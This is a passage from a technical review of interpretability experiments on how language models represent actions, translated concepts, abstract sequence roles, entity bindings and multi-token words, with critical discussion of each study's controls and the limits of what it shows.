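where r_mean is the average over all actions and s sets how strongly the vector points towards a particular action. State words had their own mean. In the control, they shuffled the vectors, so that "attack" might receive the vector for "stack" instead of "pick up". Accuracy was consistently higher with the right vectors than with the shuffled ones.

This is evidence that the model uses what the vectors encode about each action, because shuffling changes only where the vectors go. It is much weaker evidence that the averages can replace the original embeddings. The model kept reasonable accuracy even when every action received the same vector, which can't distinguish one action from another. The information identifying each action must have come from elsewhere, such as the rules in the prompt, the reasoning outside the edited stretch or the unedited layers.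 Successful chains of reasoning typically had 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, and the experiment edited only the action and state words in 2,000 of them.

The single shared vector corresponds to the grand average proposed as a control for leaks on the boards. Comparing the right vectors with it would show whether the right vectors help. Comparing them with shuffled vectors can't show this, because the whole difference could arise from the shuffled vectors doing harm.

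The values of s, 10 and 20, are another reason for caution, because they probably exaggerated the differences between actions well beyond anything the model normally produces. Averaging shortens vectors, so some enlargement makes sense, but even if the 14 namings had nothing in common, the individual vectors would typically be only about 3.7 times as long as their average. The shuffled vectors had the same problem, so comparing them with the replacements is still fair, but the comparison doesn't show how the model would respond to averages of natural size.

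In a third experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted each naming's own vectors from the embeddings to undo the adaptation. When they edited layers 10 to 20, this lowered accuracy by 2.3 points (± 0.99) more than subtracting shuffled vectors did. When they edited layers 10 to 30, the difference was 2.9 points (± 1.06). The adaptation seems to matter, but a difference of 2.9 points doesn't account for much of the model's performance. The edit covered only part of the reasoning, so the model may have been able to compensate later.

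The most puzzling result comes from a smaller test that mixed in shuffled vectors from the same naming, as in the first experiment. Accuracy rose in the earliest layers and fell between roughly layers 5 and 20. It rose again from about layer 30, by about as much as with the correct vectors. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the vectors for different actions share some structure. But centring removes anything that all four actions have in common, so the shared structure could only be a feature of some of them, such as "stack" and "unstack" both involving a second block.

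Until someone explains these gains, improvements in the later layers are poor evidence that the model uses the meaning of a particular action. This includes the cross-naming result at layer 40, which has the lowest p-value. The results around layer 20 are more convincing because random vectors didn't help there and shuffled ones made results worse.

### Averaging a noun over languages

Dumas and colleagues used a simpler task and found much larger effects. Their prompts give five examples of words translated from one language to another, followed by a new word to translate. In one case, the model must translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The experimenters replace the embedding at the last token of the French word with one from a prompt about "book". If the model then produces the Chinese word for "book", the concept has changed while the output language has stayed the same.

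This can work even if the model represents each concept separately in each language, since it might have learned to translate the German "Buch" directly into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the embeddings for "book" over five prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They reasoned that averaging would keep the concept if the languages shared a representation of it, but would produce an unusable mixture if each language had its own.

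The average worked in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for the new concept when the replacement started at any layer from 0 to 15 and continued to the last layer. When it started later, the model translated the original word, because information about that word had already reached the position that makes the prediction. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found, in more recent models, that such replacements succeed only if they start early.

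The average over several languages produced the intended word with an even higher probability than an embedding from a single prompt. To check whether this was only because averaging removes noise, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five prompts with different examples but the same pair of languages, German and Italian. The probability did not increase. Averaging over several languages also raised the probability in five other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B.

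In another test, the model had to define the averaged concept. Its definitions were at least comparable in similarity to dictionary definitions to those it wrote when given an ordinary prompt with the word itself. The averages therefore contained enough information for a task other than translation.

These experiments meet a stricter standard than comparing right and wrong prototypes, because the replacement has to produce one particular word. That word doesn't express the original prompt's concept and isn't in the output language of the other prompts.

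### How much the language averages show

In the main experiment, Chinese was one of the five input languages, so the average for "book" included the embedding of the Chinese word that the model was supposed to produce. This weakens the claim that averaging improves translation. The replacement also worked with German as the only input language, so it doesn't depend on including Chinese, but the additional gain from averaging might.

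Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided the problem by leaving both languages of the target prompt, as well as English, out of the average. For translation from French to English, for instance, they averaged over 42 pairs of other languages. They tested 256 pairs of concepts on 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B saved during its training. From early in training, the model produced the inserted concept's word at least as often as it translated that word correctly in an ordinary prompt, for most language pairs.

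Körner and colleagues also looked at why the average sometimes did better. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the unedited model produced "avocado" where the dataset's answer was "attorney". Few other languages use the same word for both, so the average over languages favours the right meaning. Similarly, the model copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, but produced "tower" after the replacement. They conclude that some apparent gains come from choosing another sense or no longer copying, rather than from better translation. This is useful evidence for the study of concepts because it means averaging removed something specific to the French word.

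A further control used embeddings from prompts that copy an English word. These embeddings worked about as well as the average over many languages, or somewhat worse, when the output language was Russian or Chinese, and slightly better when it was English. The replacement can therefore succeed without averaging, at least when the single language is as common in the training data as English.

An average over languages could also succeed without any shared representation. Suppose a model has a separate representation of "book" for each language, and a separate route from each to the Chinese word. If the routes are roughly linear and don't interfere, an average over five languages would activate each route at a fifth of its usual strength, and the five contributions would add up to a normal one. A transfer test would distinguish shared from separate representations by training a probe to recognise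 "book" in four languages and testing it on a fifth.

### Stable representations and the ones a model relies on

Averaging over names or languages picks out what stays the same, which isn't necessarily what the model relies on most. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found what stays the same and what the model relies on most in different places in the models. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models on seven relations between words, such as "is the opposite of", and presented each relation as English examples, as French or Spanish examples, and as multiple-choice questions.

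They ranked attention heads by how much a head's output raised the probability of the correct answer when they copied it into a prompt with scrambled examples. They also ranked the heads by how consistently their outputs grouped prompts by relation, regardless of format. The top 20 heads in the two rankings had at most four heads in common in any model, and at most one in three of the four models.

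Adding up the outputs of the top heads gives one vector for each ranking. Opiełka and colleagues added these vectors to prompts in which Llama 3.1 70B would otherwise translate an English word into French. For the word "salty", the vector from the most influential heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points when the vector came from English examples. When it came from multiple-choice questions, it raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vector from the most consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" in both cases, by 49 points with English examples and 35 with multiple-choice questions. In general, the consistent heads had weaker effects than the influential heads when the formats matched, but more reliable effects when the formats differed.

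The small effects in Blocksworld might have a similar explanation. Averaging across namings removes whatever the model encodes differently for each naming, and the model may depend on some of that information to plan.

### Single concepts, not wholes

The translation experiments are good evidence that a model can use a representation of "book" or "lemon" taken from other languages, though Dumas and colleagues note that they tested only very simple concepts. The Blocksworld experiments are weaker evidence that QwQ-32B forms a representation of "stack" that is partly independent of the word for it. Both sets of experiments concern single concepts, and neither tests whether the model builds a larger concept from such representations.

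Blocksworld would be a natural place to try this. Moving a block from the table onto another block takes two actions, "pick up" and "stack". An experimenter could train a probe to read the new arrangement of blocks from the embeddings that follow the two action words, then replace the embeddings of those words with their cross-naming averages. If the probe still gave the right arrangement, and gave a different one when "stack" was replaced with "put down", the model would be computing the result from the actions rather than the particular words. The prompt and the earlier reasoning would have to omit the new arrangement, since the model could otherwise copy it.

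## Abstract roles in sequence rules and the training data that produce them

Every object on the boards has its own token counts, and no prototype experiment could fully separate the two. But any two words can fit a rule such as "the third item repeats the first", so researchers can test whether a network represents the roles in the rule separately from the words that fill them.

In the usual task, a model reads one or more three-item examples of a rule and then completes a new example. After "moon cake moon", the correct continuation of "salt tree" is "salt", because the third item repeats the first. After "moon cake cake", it is "tree". Researchers call these rules ABA and ABB, where A is the role of whatever item comes first and B is the role of whatever item comes second. Psychologists have used similar patterns to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

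### Two contexts that end in the same token

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests pretrained language models on this task, using tokens drawn at random from each model's vocabulary. To separate a token's role from its identity, the paper uses pairs of contexts in which the same token ends the example but has a different role in each context. The table shows a simplified pair with one example each.

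| Run | Example | New items | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | moon cake **moon** (ABA) | salt tree | salt |
| Source | cake moon **moon** (ABB) | tree salt | salt |
| Base, with the source's embedding of the bold "moon" | moon cake **moon** | salt tree | "tree" if the embedding carries the role |

The two examples differ in whether "moon" repeats the first item or the second. The bold tokens are identical and in the same position, and both examples contain "moon" twice and "cake" once, so token identity, position and token counts cannot explain a difference between the bold tokens' embeddings.

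The predicted answer, "tree", can't have been copied from the source, because both unedited runs end in "salt". On the boards, however, a successful swap should produce the same token as the source board's own answer.

A second kind of pair tests for token identity. Both contexts follow the same rule, but the new items trade places ("salt tree" and "tree salt"), so the answers differ while the roles stay the same. For both kinds of pair, Yang and colleagues measured how far copying an activation moved the model's scores towards the predicted answer:

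s = [f*(tree) − f*(salt)] − [f(tree) − f(salt)]

where f is the score of a word in the unedited base run and f* its score after the edit.

### Three kinds of attention head

Llama-3.1 70B completed 95% of the patterns correctly after two examples. Yang and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time and found three groups of heads that work in sequence.

| Head | Layers | Where it attends | What its output mainly encodes |
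|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction head | early | from the third item of an example to the earlier copy of that item | the role of the third item |
| Symbolic induction head | middle | from the end of the prompt to the third items of the examples | the role that the next token should have |
| Retrieval head | late | from the end of the prompt to the new item with that role | the token itself |

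Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect.

The role representations depend partly on token identity. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the first two groups of heads across prompts with different tokens. Outputs for the same role were similar even when the tokens differed, but they were more similar when they shared a token. The researchers then trained a decoder to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens and tested it on entirely different ones. The decoder was more than 98% accurate for both groups, so part of each output encodes the rule in a form that carries over to new tokens.

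Interventions can also transfer between prompts with different tokens. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the same three stages in three model families. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on single-example prompts from 17% to 88%. Activations from the induction stage worked even when the two prompts shared no tokens.

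Yang and colleagues found all three groups of heads in every Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 model they tested. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The researchers also found the same three stages in letter-string and verbal analogies, although different relations in the verbal analogies often depended on different heads.

### A role made from relative position

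An attention head can output a token's role without the token's identity because the vectors that determine where it attends are different from the vectors it copies. Yang and colleagues propose that a symbol abstraction head compares queries and keys to find the earlier occurrence of a token, then copies only that occurrence's position within the example. The final "moon" in "moon cake moon" therefore receives something like "first", and the final "moon" in "cake moon moon" receives something like "second". On this account, the role A is the position "first in the example".

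Their measurements fit this proposal. The queries of these heads mainly encoded token identity, the keys encoded a mixture of token and role, and the values mainly encoded role. But they measured the values at the first two items of each example, where role A is always first and role B is always second, so the measurement can't distinguish role from position. A longer rule such as AABA could separate them, because A fills both of the first two positions.

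Yang and colleagues used longer rules for the symbolic induction heads and found that these heads' queries and keys mainly encode position within an example. This explains how the heads find the third items of earlier examples when the model has to produce a third item.

These roles therefore depend on a token's relative position, but not on its identity or absolute position. Removing all information about a token's place within its example would probably remove the role as well.

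### Role vectors and the flip rate

Researchers can't tell from pretrained models which features of the training data led to such roles. For *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained networks from scratch on a version of the task with one example and two new items, five tokens in all. Most of the networks had the same design and size as GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads.

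Three heads in the first layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the networks did not develop the other two groups of heads. Li and Webb conclude that the embedding of the last token instead changes gradually across layers until it encodes the answer.

Part of the evidence for this comes from probes. The prompts all used the same two new items, such as 7 and 8, in either order. On ABA prompts, a probe learned to detect whether 7 was the answer, which under that rule is the same as whether 7 comes first. On ABB prompts the answer is the second item, so the probe should be right if it had learned "7 is the answer" and wrong every time if it had learned "7 comes first". Averaged over both directions of transfer, the probes tracked the order of the items perfectly in layers 0 to 4 and the answer perfectly from layer 7 onwards.

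The late result is good evidence that the network has applied the rule by then. The early result is weaker evidence of an abstract role, because the probe reads the embedding of the last token, which is 8 whenever 7 comes first. Token identity alone would therefore be enough for a perfect score.

The main test uses averages. Let h be the embedding of the example's third token after a given layer. Li and Webb define a role vector for each rule as the mean of h over 1,000 prompts:

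r(ABA) = mean of h over ABA prompts, r(ABB) = mean of h over ABB prompts

They built both sets of prompts from the same 500 pairs of tokens, using each pair in both orders. The token terms in the two averages are therefore equal and cancel in the difference, which the prototypes on the boards could not guarantee. To change the role in a new ABA prompt, they compute

h′ = h − r(ABA) + r(ABB)

at every layer, and do the reverse for ABB prompts. Unlike replacing an embedding with a prototype, this leaves whatever h encodes about its own token in place. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the edited network gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. The test prompts use new combinations of tokens.

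If the edit merely disrupted the network, the network might choose between the two new items at random and so flip about half the time. Flip rates near 100% in both directions rule this out. A possible concern is that the edit grows with depth. Each layer adds its output to the existing embedding, so the vectors added after successive layers accumulate, and by the last layers the total change may be several times the natural difference between the roles. Repeating the edit at a single layer would show whether the result depends on this accumulation.

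### How the training data changes the flip rate

Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways.

| What they varied | Flip rate with the least diverse data | Flip rate with the most diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 upwards |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all were tied | 98% when none were |
| Vocabulary size | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 upwards |
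| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

Varying the number of examples was the least informative of the four experiments, because networks trained on very few examples memorised them and failed on new prompts. A network that can't do the task wouldn't be expected to represent its roles. In the other three experiments, the networks with low flip rates were still accurate on new prompts of the kind they had been trained on, so we can't tell from accuracy whether a network had a role vector that worked across tokens.

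If each token fills only one role, the network can identify the rule without comparing tokens. Suppose half of the vocabulary fills only role A and the other half only role B. The third token of the example then determines the rule, because an A token there means ABA and a B token means ABB. The network can simply learn which tokens belong to each half. This is the nested design described earlier for objects on the boards, applied to roles.

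Li and Webb tested for the shortcut by reversing the roles, so tokens that had always been A now appeared as B. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks failed if training had tied every token to one role. With larger vocabularies, networks answered correctly at every level of bias, even when every token had been tied to one role. Learning separate lists of A and B tokens gets harder as the lists get longer, whereas comparing two tokens is equally hard for any vocabulary size.

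The flip rate is harder to measure in this experiment. Li and Webb computed the role vectors from prompts that respected the training roles, then tested the swap on prompts that reversed them. When all tokens are tied to roles, the ABA average contains only one kind of token and the ABB average only the other, so their difference may encode the kind of token rather than the role. The near-zero flip rate is evidence that this difference doesn't work as a role for the reversed tokens, but the unedited network also fails on some of these prompts, which makes a flip hard to define. The reversed-role accuracies are the clearer result.

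Vocabulary size matters, probably because a network with a small vocabulary can learn examples individually. With 50 tokens, there are 4,900 possible three-token examples (50 × 49 × 2), and each appears about 400 times in two million training prompts. With 500 tokens, each appears about four times. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million possible examples, so most never appear in training.

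The two-rule and ten-rule sets differ in more than the number of rules. Each of the ten rules has five items instead of three, and some involve a third role, as in ABCBA. Li and Webb also had to edit the fifth item rather than the third, because ABABA and ABABB differ only in the fifth. More rules probably make memorising harder, but a fairer comparison would use rules of the same length in both sets.

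Training data also determined what the networks on the boards learned. They represented composites only if training had hidden whole objects, because without such examples the concept had no benefit. For sequence rules, a role is always useful for the task, but another solution is good enough when the data is limited.

### Longer training and smaller networks

Li and Webb measured the flip rate for each vocabulary size when the network first reached 95% accuracy. When they continued training on vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95% accuracy. The delay resembles grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later, but these networks were already accurate on new prompts before the flip rate rose.

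A much smaller network, with two layers, two heads per layer and about half a million parameters, skipped the first phase. On the same vocabulary of 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96% when it became accurate, compared with 0% for the network with 86 million parameters. The smaller network needed more steps to reach that point. Role vectors can therefore form without diverse data. When diversity is low, a large network can be accurate without them for a while, but a network with less capacity may not be able to.

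Li and Webb describe the early solution as non-symbolic and based on simple token statistics. But no tokens are tied to roles, so a single token gives no information about the rule, and the network must use at least pairs of tokens. A low flip rate could also have other explanations. The network might encode the role in a different direction for each token, which averaging over tokens would cancel, as it did for some of the difference between nouns and verbs. Or it might compare the example's tokens at the last position, in which case an edit to the third token's role would come too late or have no effect. A probe trained on some tokens and tested on others, applied at several positions, could distinguish these cases.

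### Networks without attention

Attention seems well suited to this task because it compares tokens directly and separates finding a token from copying its content. Li and Webb removed such features one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The flip rate was still 100% in networks that used separate MLP weights for each position, and in networks that computed queries, keys and values with a single shared matrix. When a small network replaced the multiplication of queries and keys, the rate averaged about 90% and varied more between runs.

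They also trained a plain MLP, which has no attention and receives all the tokens joined into one vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. With tied tokens and a small vocabulary, it failed on reversed roles, as the transformers did.

The flip rate means something slightly different in the MLP because the network has no separate embedding for the third token, so Li and Webb added the role vector to its entire hidden state. The result is evidence that the MLP encodes the rule in a form that works across tokens, but not that it attaches a role to a particular token. How the MLP compares the tokens is still unknown.

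These experiments also help explain why GPT-2 did badly in the study by Yang and colleagues, who suggested that such mechanisms may emerge only above a certain size of model or training set. A network the size of GPT-2 Small develops role vectors when trained only on this task, so model size alone can't be the obstacle.

### Composing functions by position

Some networks handle new tokens correctly by keeping track of places, without inferring a role from relations between tokens. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a small transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers that learns symbols and functions from its prompt. For example, the prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give one use of a function S:

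B S D = pink blue pink

Here S outputs the colour of its second argument, then of its first, then of its second again. The network must apply S to new arguments, so "A S B" should give "blue red blue". It did this correctly in 94% of test cases. Tang and colleagues traced how:

1. Each colour in the definition receives the place of its symbol on the left. Pink comes from D, the third item, and blue from B, the first, so the definition becomes "third, first, third".
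2. Each colour receives the place of its symbol in the question. Red is now "first" and blue is "third".
3. The decoder goes through "third, first, third" and outputs the colour with the matching place each time.

To test this, they swapped the place codes of the two arguments at the start of the second step. Attention in the final step shifted to the wrong colour, as predicted, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling the codes did not cause the same systematic shift. Accuracy did not fall further because other heads do similar work.

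Linear probes could not identify the function from any embedding better than chance. The network applies S as a whole, but its information about S is a list of places spread over several colour tokens, so a search for a single embedding of S would find nothing. Studies of composite concepts that look only for a single embedding could therefore miss concepts that the network uses.

Relying on position also makes the network brittle. When Tang and colleagues wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", performance dropped to chance because the network had learned to treat the second item as the function. Its codes for position and token are independent, but it doesn't recognise the role "function" apart from the position where it always occurred in training. To prevent this, the training data would have to vary the position of the function symbol, as it did the colours.

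### Binding entities by order

A related problem arises when a prompt describes several things of the same kind. If Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that it adds a matching label, a binding ID, to the embeddings of each pair:

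embedding of the kth person = f(person) + b(k), embedding of the kth country = g(country) + c(k)

The label depends on the pair's number, k, but not on the names in the pair. To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the first and second pairs' labels by averaging over 500 contexts, then used it to swap the two countries' labels in LLaMA 30B. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now matched each person with the other country. Swapping the people's labels instead had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

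The labels also carried over between tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in a task about three people and countries with labels computed from sentences about coloured shapes, accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 33% for chance.

They then changed the positions that attention assigns to the stored embeddings, gradually moving the two people past each other. This barely affected the answers, so they concluded that binding doesn't depend on position. But the embeddings already contained the labels by then, so the test can't show whether the model used position to create them.

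*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that the labels reflect the order in which a text lists things. Each list in the study places seven objects in seven boxes. One starts with coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the embeddings of the boxes lay along one main direction, sorted from first to last. As Dai and colleagues moved Box Z's embedding further along this direction, the model's answer for what the box contained changed to the stone, then the map, then later objects.

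Extra words at the start of the prompt shifted the absolute positions of all the boxes, but this shift had almost no correlation with the boxes' place along this direction. The two studies are therefore compatible. A binding ID is independent of absolute position but encodes order, or position relative to the other items in the list. The same is true of the role "first place in the example" in the study by Yang and colleagues.

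Li and Webb trained small networks on a two-pair version of this task, and the diversity of the training data again affected the results. Exchanging the labels for the first and second pair flipped the answer in 100% of cases when any token could be an entity or an attribute in training, but in only 44% when each token was always one or the other. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the rate was 23%.

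### Binding by content in longer lists

An order code works well for two or three pairs but becomes unreliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups, using a swap in which order and content predict different answers. Suppose the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. A second prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. The experimenters copy the embedding of the last token from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer.

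| Mechanism | What the copied embedding carries | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | nothing relevant | tea |

At the beginning and end of a 20-item list, the models mostly gave the positional answer. In the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from neighbouring groups, as if the order code were less precise there. Feng and Steinhardt likewise found that models confuse binding IDs that lie close together.

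Models compensated with the other two mechanisms, relying mainly on the lexical one when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive one when it came first. These models can only pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "Tim loves tea", the embedding of "tea" can include information about Tim, but not vice versa.

The copied embedding might have held the answer "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the original list. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the embedding at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. At the earlier layer, the embedding evidently held a pointer, which could not retrieve a word missing from the original list.

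They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve around i_P whose width σ depends on the place in the list, and each square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula matched the answers of Gemma-2-2B with a score of 0.95. Choosing only the group at i_P scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. A blurred positional term without the other two scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so order still explains much of the behaviour as long as the formula allows for its imprecision.

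Averaging over many prompts that ask about the second pair, each with different names and foods, would keep the order code but remove the lexical and reflexive information, much as the cross-naming averages in Blocksworld removed what was specific to each naming. The model could probably still answer from such an average in a list of three pairs, but in the middle of a list of 20 it would often choose a neighbouring pair, even though the unedited model can find the right one by content.

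## Merging tokens into words and phrases

If a language model has assembled the word "mammal" from the tokens "m", "amm" and "al", it might be able to work with one embedding instead of three from then on. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) test this with a method they call Constituent-Aware Pooling. They run a model up to a chosen layer, merge the embeddings of each word or phrase into a single vector, and run the remaining layers on the shorter sequence.

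The prompt "a small flying mammal is called a", whose answer is "bat", has nine tokens if "mammal" is split into "m", "amm" and "al". Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and these three tokens have the embeddings (2, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 2).

| Way of merging | Vector for "mammal" |
|---|---|
| Mean | (2, 2) |
| Sum | (6, 6) |
| Maximum of each number | (4, 4) |
| Last token only | (4, 2) |

The model then continues with seven embeddings. Aljaafari and colleagues use an automatic parser to find phrase boundaries. If the parser marks "a small flying mammal" as one phrase and "is called a" as another, only two embeddings remain.

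The mean in this table averages three embeddings from one input, so it removes much less information than a prototype, which averages over many inputs. It preserves the context and the full mixture of "m", "amm" and "al". If the model still answers "bat", that isn't evidence that it represents "mammal" independently of the tokens. A wrong answer would also be ambiguous, because pooling removes two positions from the sequence, whereas a prototype experiment on the boards keeps every square.

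### Accuracy by depth

Aljaafari and colleagues gave eight models three tasks based on WordNet, a database of English words. The models had to name a term from its definition, give a synonym of a word, or give a more general word, such as "animal" for "cat". They scored each model only on the prompts it had answered correctly before the edit, which were a minority. Llama3-8B named 25% of the terms correctly, and GPT-2 small gave the expected synonym in under 3% of cases, or about 200 prompts.

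The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on definitions with mean pooling. The depths run from the first layers (1%) to the top of the network (100%).

| Model | Words, 1% | 25% | 75% | 100% | Phrases, 1% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 78.7 | 45.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 89.9 | 78.2 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
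| Gemma-2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama3-3B | 26.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 2.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama3-8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 91.2 | 76.8 | 58.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 94.4 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 62.2 |

The paper omits the phrase results for Gemma and Llama3 because pooling made their output unusable.

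Merging words hurt performance far more in the other two tasks. On synonyms, Llama3-8B lost 99.9 points when words were merged at the first layers, 83.5 a quarter of the way up, 50.6 three quarters of the way up and 10.0 at the top. These prompts are short, so merging words removes 9% to 30% of their tokens on average, compared with 3% to 10% for definitions.

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is spread across the network's layers, with no particular layer completing it. They suggest that training encourages late composition because it scores only the final prediction, which puts no direct pressure on earlier layers to combine tokens. They also cite the data processing inequality, a theorem implying that a later layer can't hold more information about an early layer than the layers in between do. But this is true of any chain of layers, whether words form early or late, so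 it doesn't favour late composition.

They also report that larger models are more fragile. The Qwen models fit this pattern on definitions, but Llama3-3B lost more than Llama3-8B at every depth. The comparison is uneven because each model has its own set of correctly answered prompts, and a larger model's set probably includes harder ones.

### What the drops measure

At the top of the network, few or no attention layers remain, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the last position. Merging a word's tokens elsewhere in the prompt can hardly affect it, and the small drops at 100% would occur whether or not the model had assembled the word. A small drop at 25% or 75% is also ambiguous, because the model may have finished assembling the word, or attention may already have copied the relevant information from its separate tokens to other positions.

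The large drops from merging phrases at the top layer probably occur because the parser groups the final "a" with "is called". Averaging that phrase would dilute the embedding that produces the prediction, while keeping the last token would leave it intact. Qwen2.5-3B lost 62.2 points at the top layer with averaging but only 2.4 when pooling kept each phrase's last token. The same merger would also hurt predictions at every earlier layer, so the phrase results are weak evidence of how the model represents the definition itself.

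Failure at the first layers is also unsurprising, because attention has barely begun to combine the tokens there. A model that assembles words by layer 5 would still fail if pooling happened at layer 1.

The results also suggest that pooling may have merged more than words. When pooling kept only the last token of each word at the first layers, Llama3-8B lost 99.97 points on definitions and Gemma-2B lost 98.5, compared with 14.9 for Qwen2.5-3B. Pooling shouldn't change the answer for a definition made up of single-token words, because there is nothing to merge. But Llama3 and Gemma put a special token before every prompt, and language models tend to attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. If the procedure merged this special token with the first word, keeping only the last token would have deleted it from every prompt. Separate results for prompts with and without multi-token words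 would show whether this happened.

Merging tokens also complicates the test by shortening the sequence. In the example, "called" moves from eighth place to sixth, and its distance from "flying" shrinks from five places to three. GPT-2's embeddings still encode the old positions, unlike those of models with rotary encoding, such as Llama3. Aljaafari and colleagues expected pooling to disturb GPT-2's positions more, but they didn't see its accuracy fall further than that of the other models.

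They ran three controls for such side effects, using models trained further on the task. The table shows accuracy on definitions after pooling a quarter of the way up, averaged over the four merging methods.

| Edit | Gemma-2B | Llama3-3B | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge each word | 67.4% | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| Merge each word and restore the vector's normal length | 58.5% | 67.1% | 95.0% |
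| Merge each word and repeat the vector to keep the sequence length | 21.2% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| Merge random groups of tokens | 23.8% | 39.0% | 37.0% |

Restoring the length of the vectors didn't help much, so their size is probably not the main problem. Repeating the merged vector resembles putting a prototype in every square of an object, but here accuracy fell below 10%. This result is hard to interpret because merging words removes only 3% of GPT-2's tokens on average. Many definitions probably contain no multi-token word, and repeating a merged vector can't change those, so the edit must have altered something else as well.

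The random groups are meant to show that linguistic structure matters, but the paper doesn't specify whether the tokens in each group were neighbours, or whether the groups matched the words in number and size. Merging distant tokens, or more of them, would do extra harm regardless of word boundaries. A fairer control would merge the same number of neighbouring tokens across a word boundary, such as "amm", "al" and "is" instead of "m", "amm" and "al". If this still did more harm than merging words, it would be evidence that words are units for the model, which is nearly the opposite of fragmented composition. None of the controls covers phrases, where the drops were largest.

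Additional training without pooling also reduced some drops considerably. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop from merging phrases at three quarters of the depth shrank from 64.6 to 14.7 points. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that the limitation comes from the architecture rather than the training.

### The last token of a word

Other experiments suggest that models assemble words early and store the result at the last token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to read the current token, the next token or one of the three previous tokens from an embedding. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a related meaning. At the last token of such words, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell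 sharply in the early layers. It also fell at the last token of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

Feucht and colleagues interpret this as erasure, in which a representation of the whole word overwrites the record of its tokens. They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens, from position p to position q:

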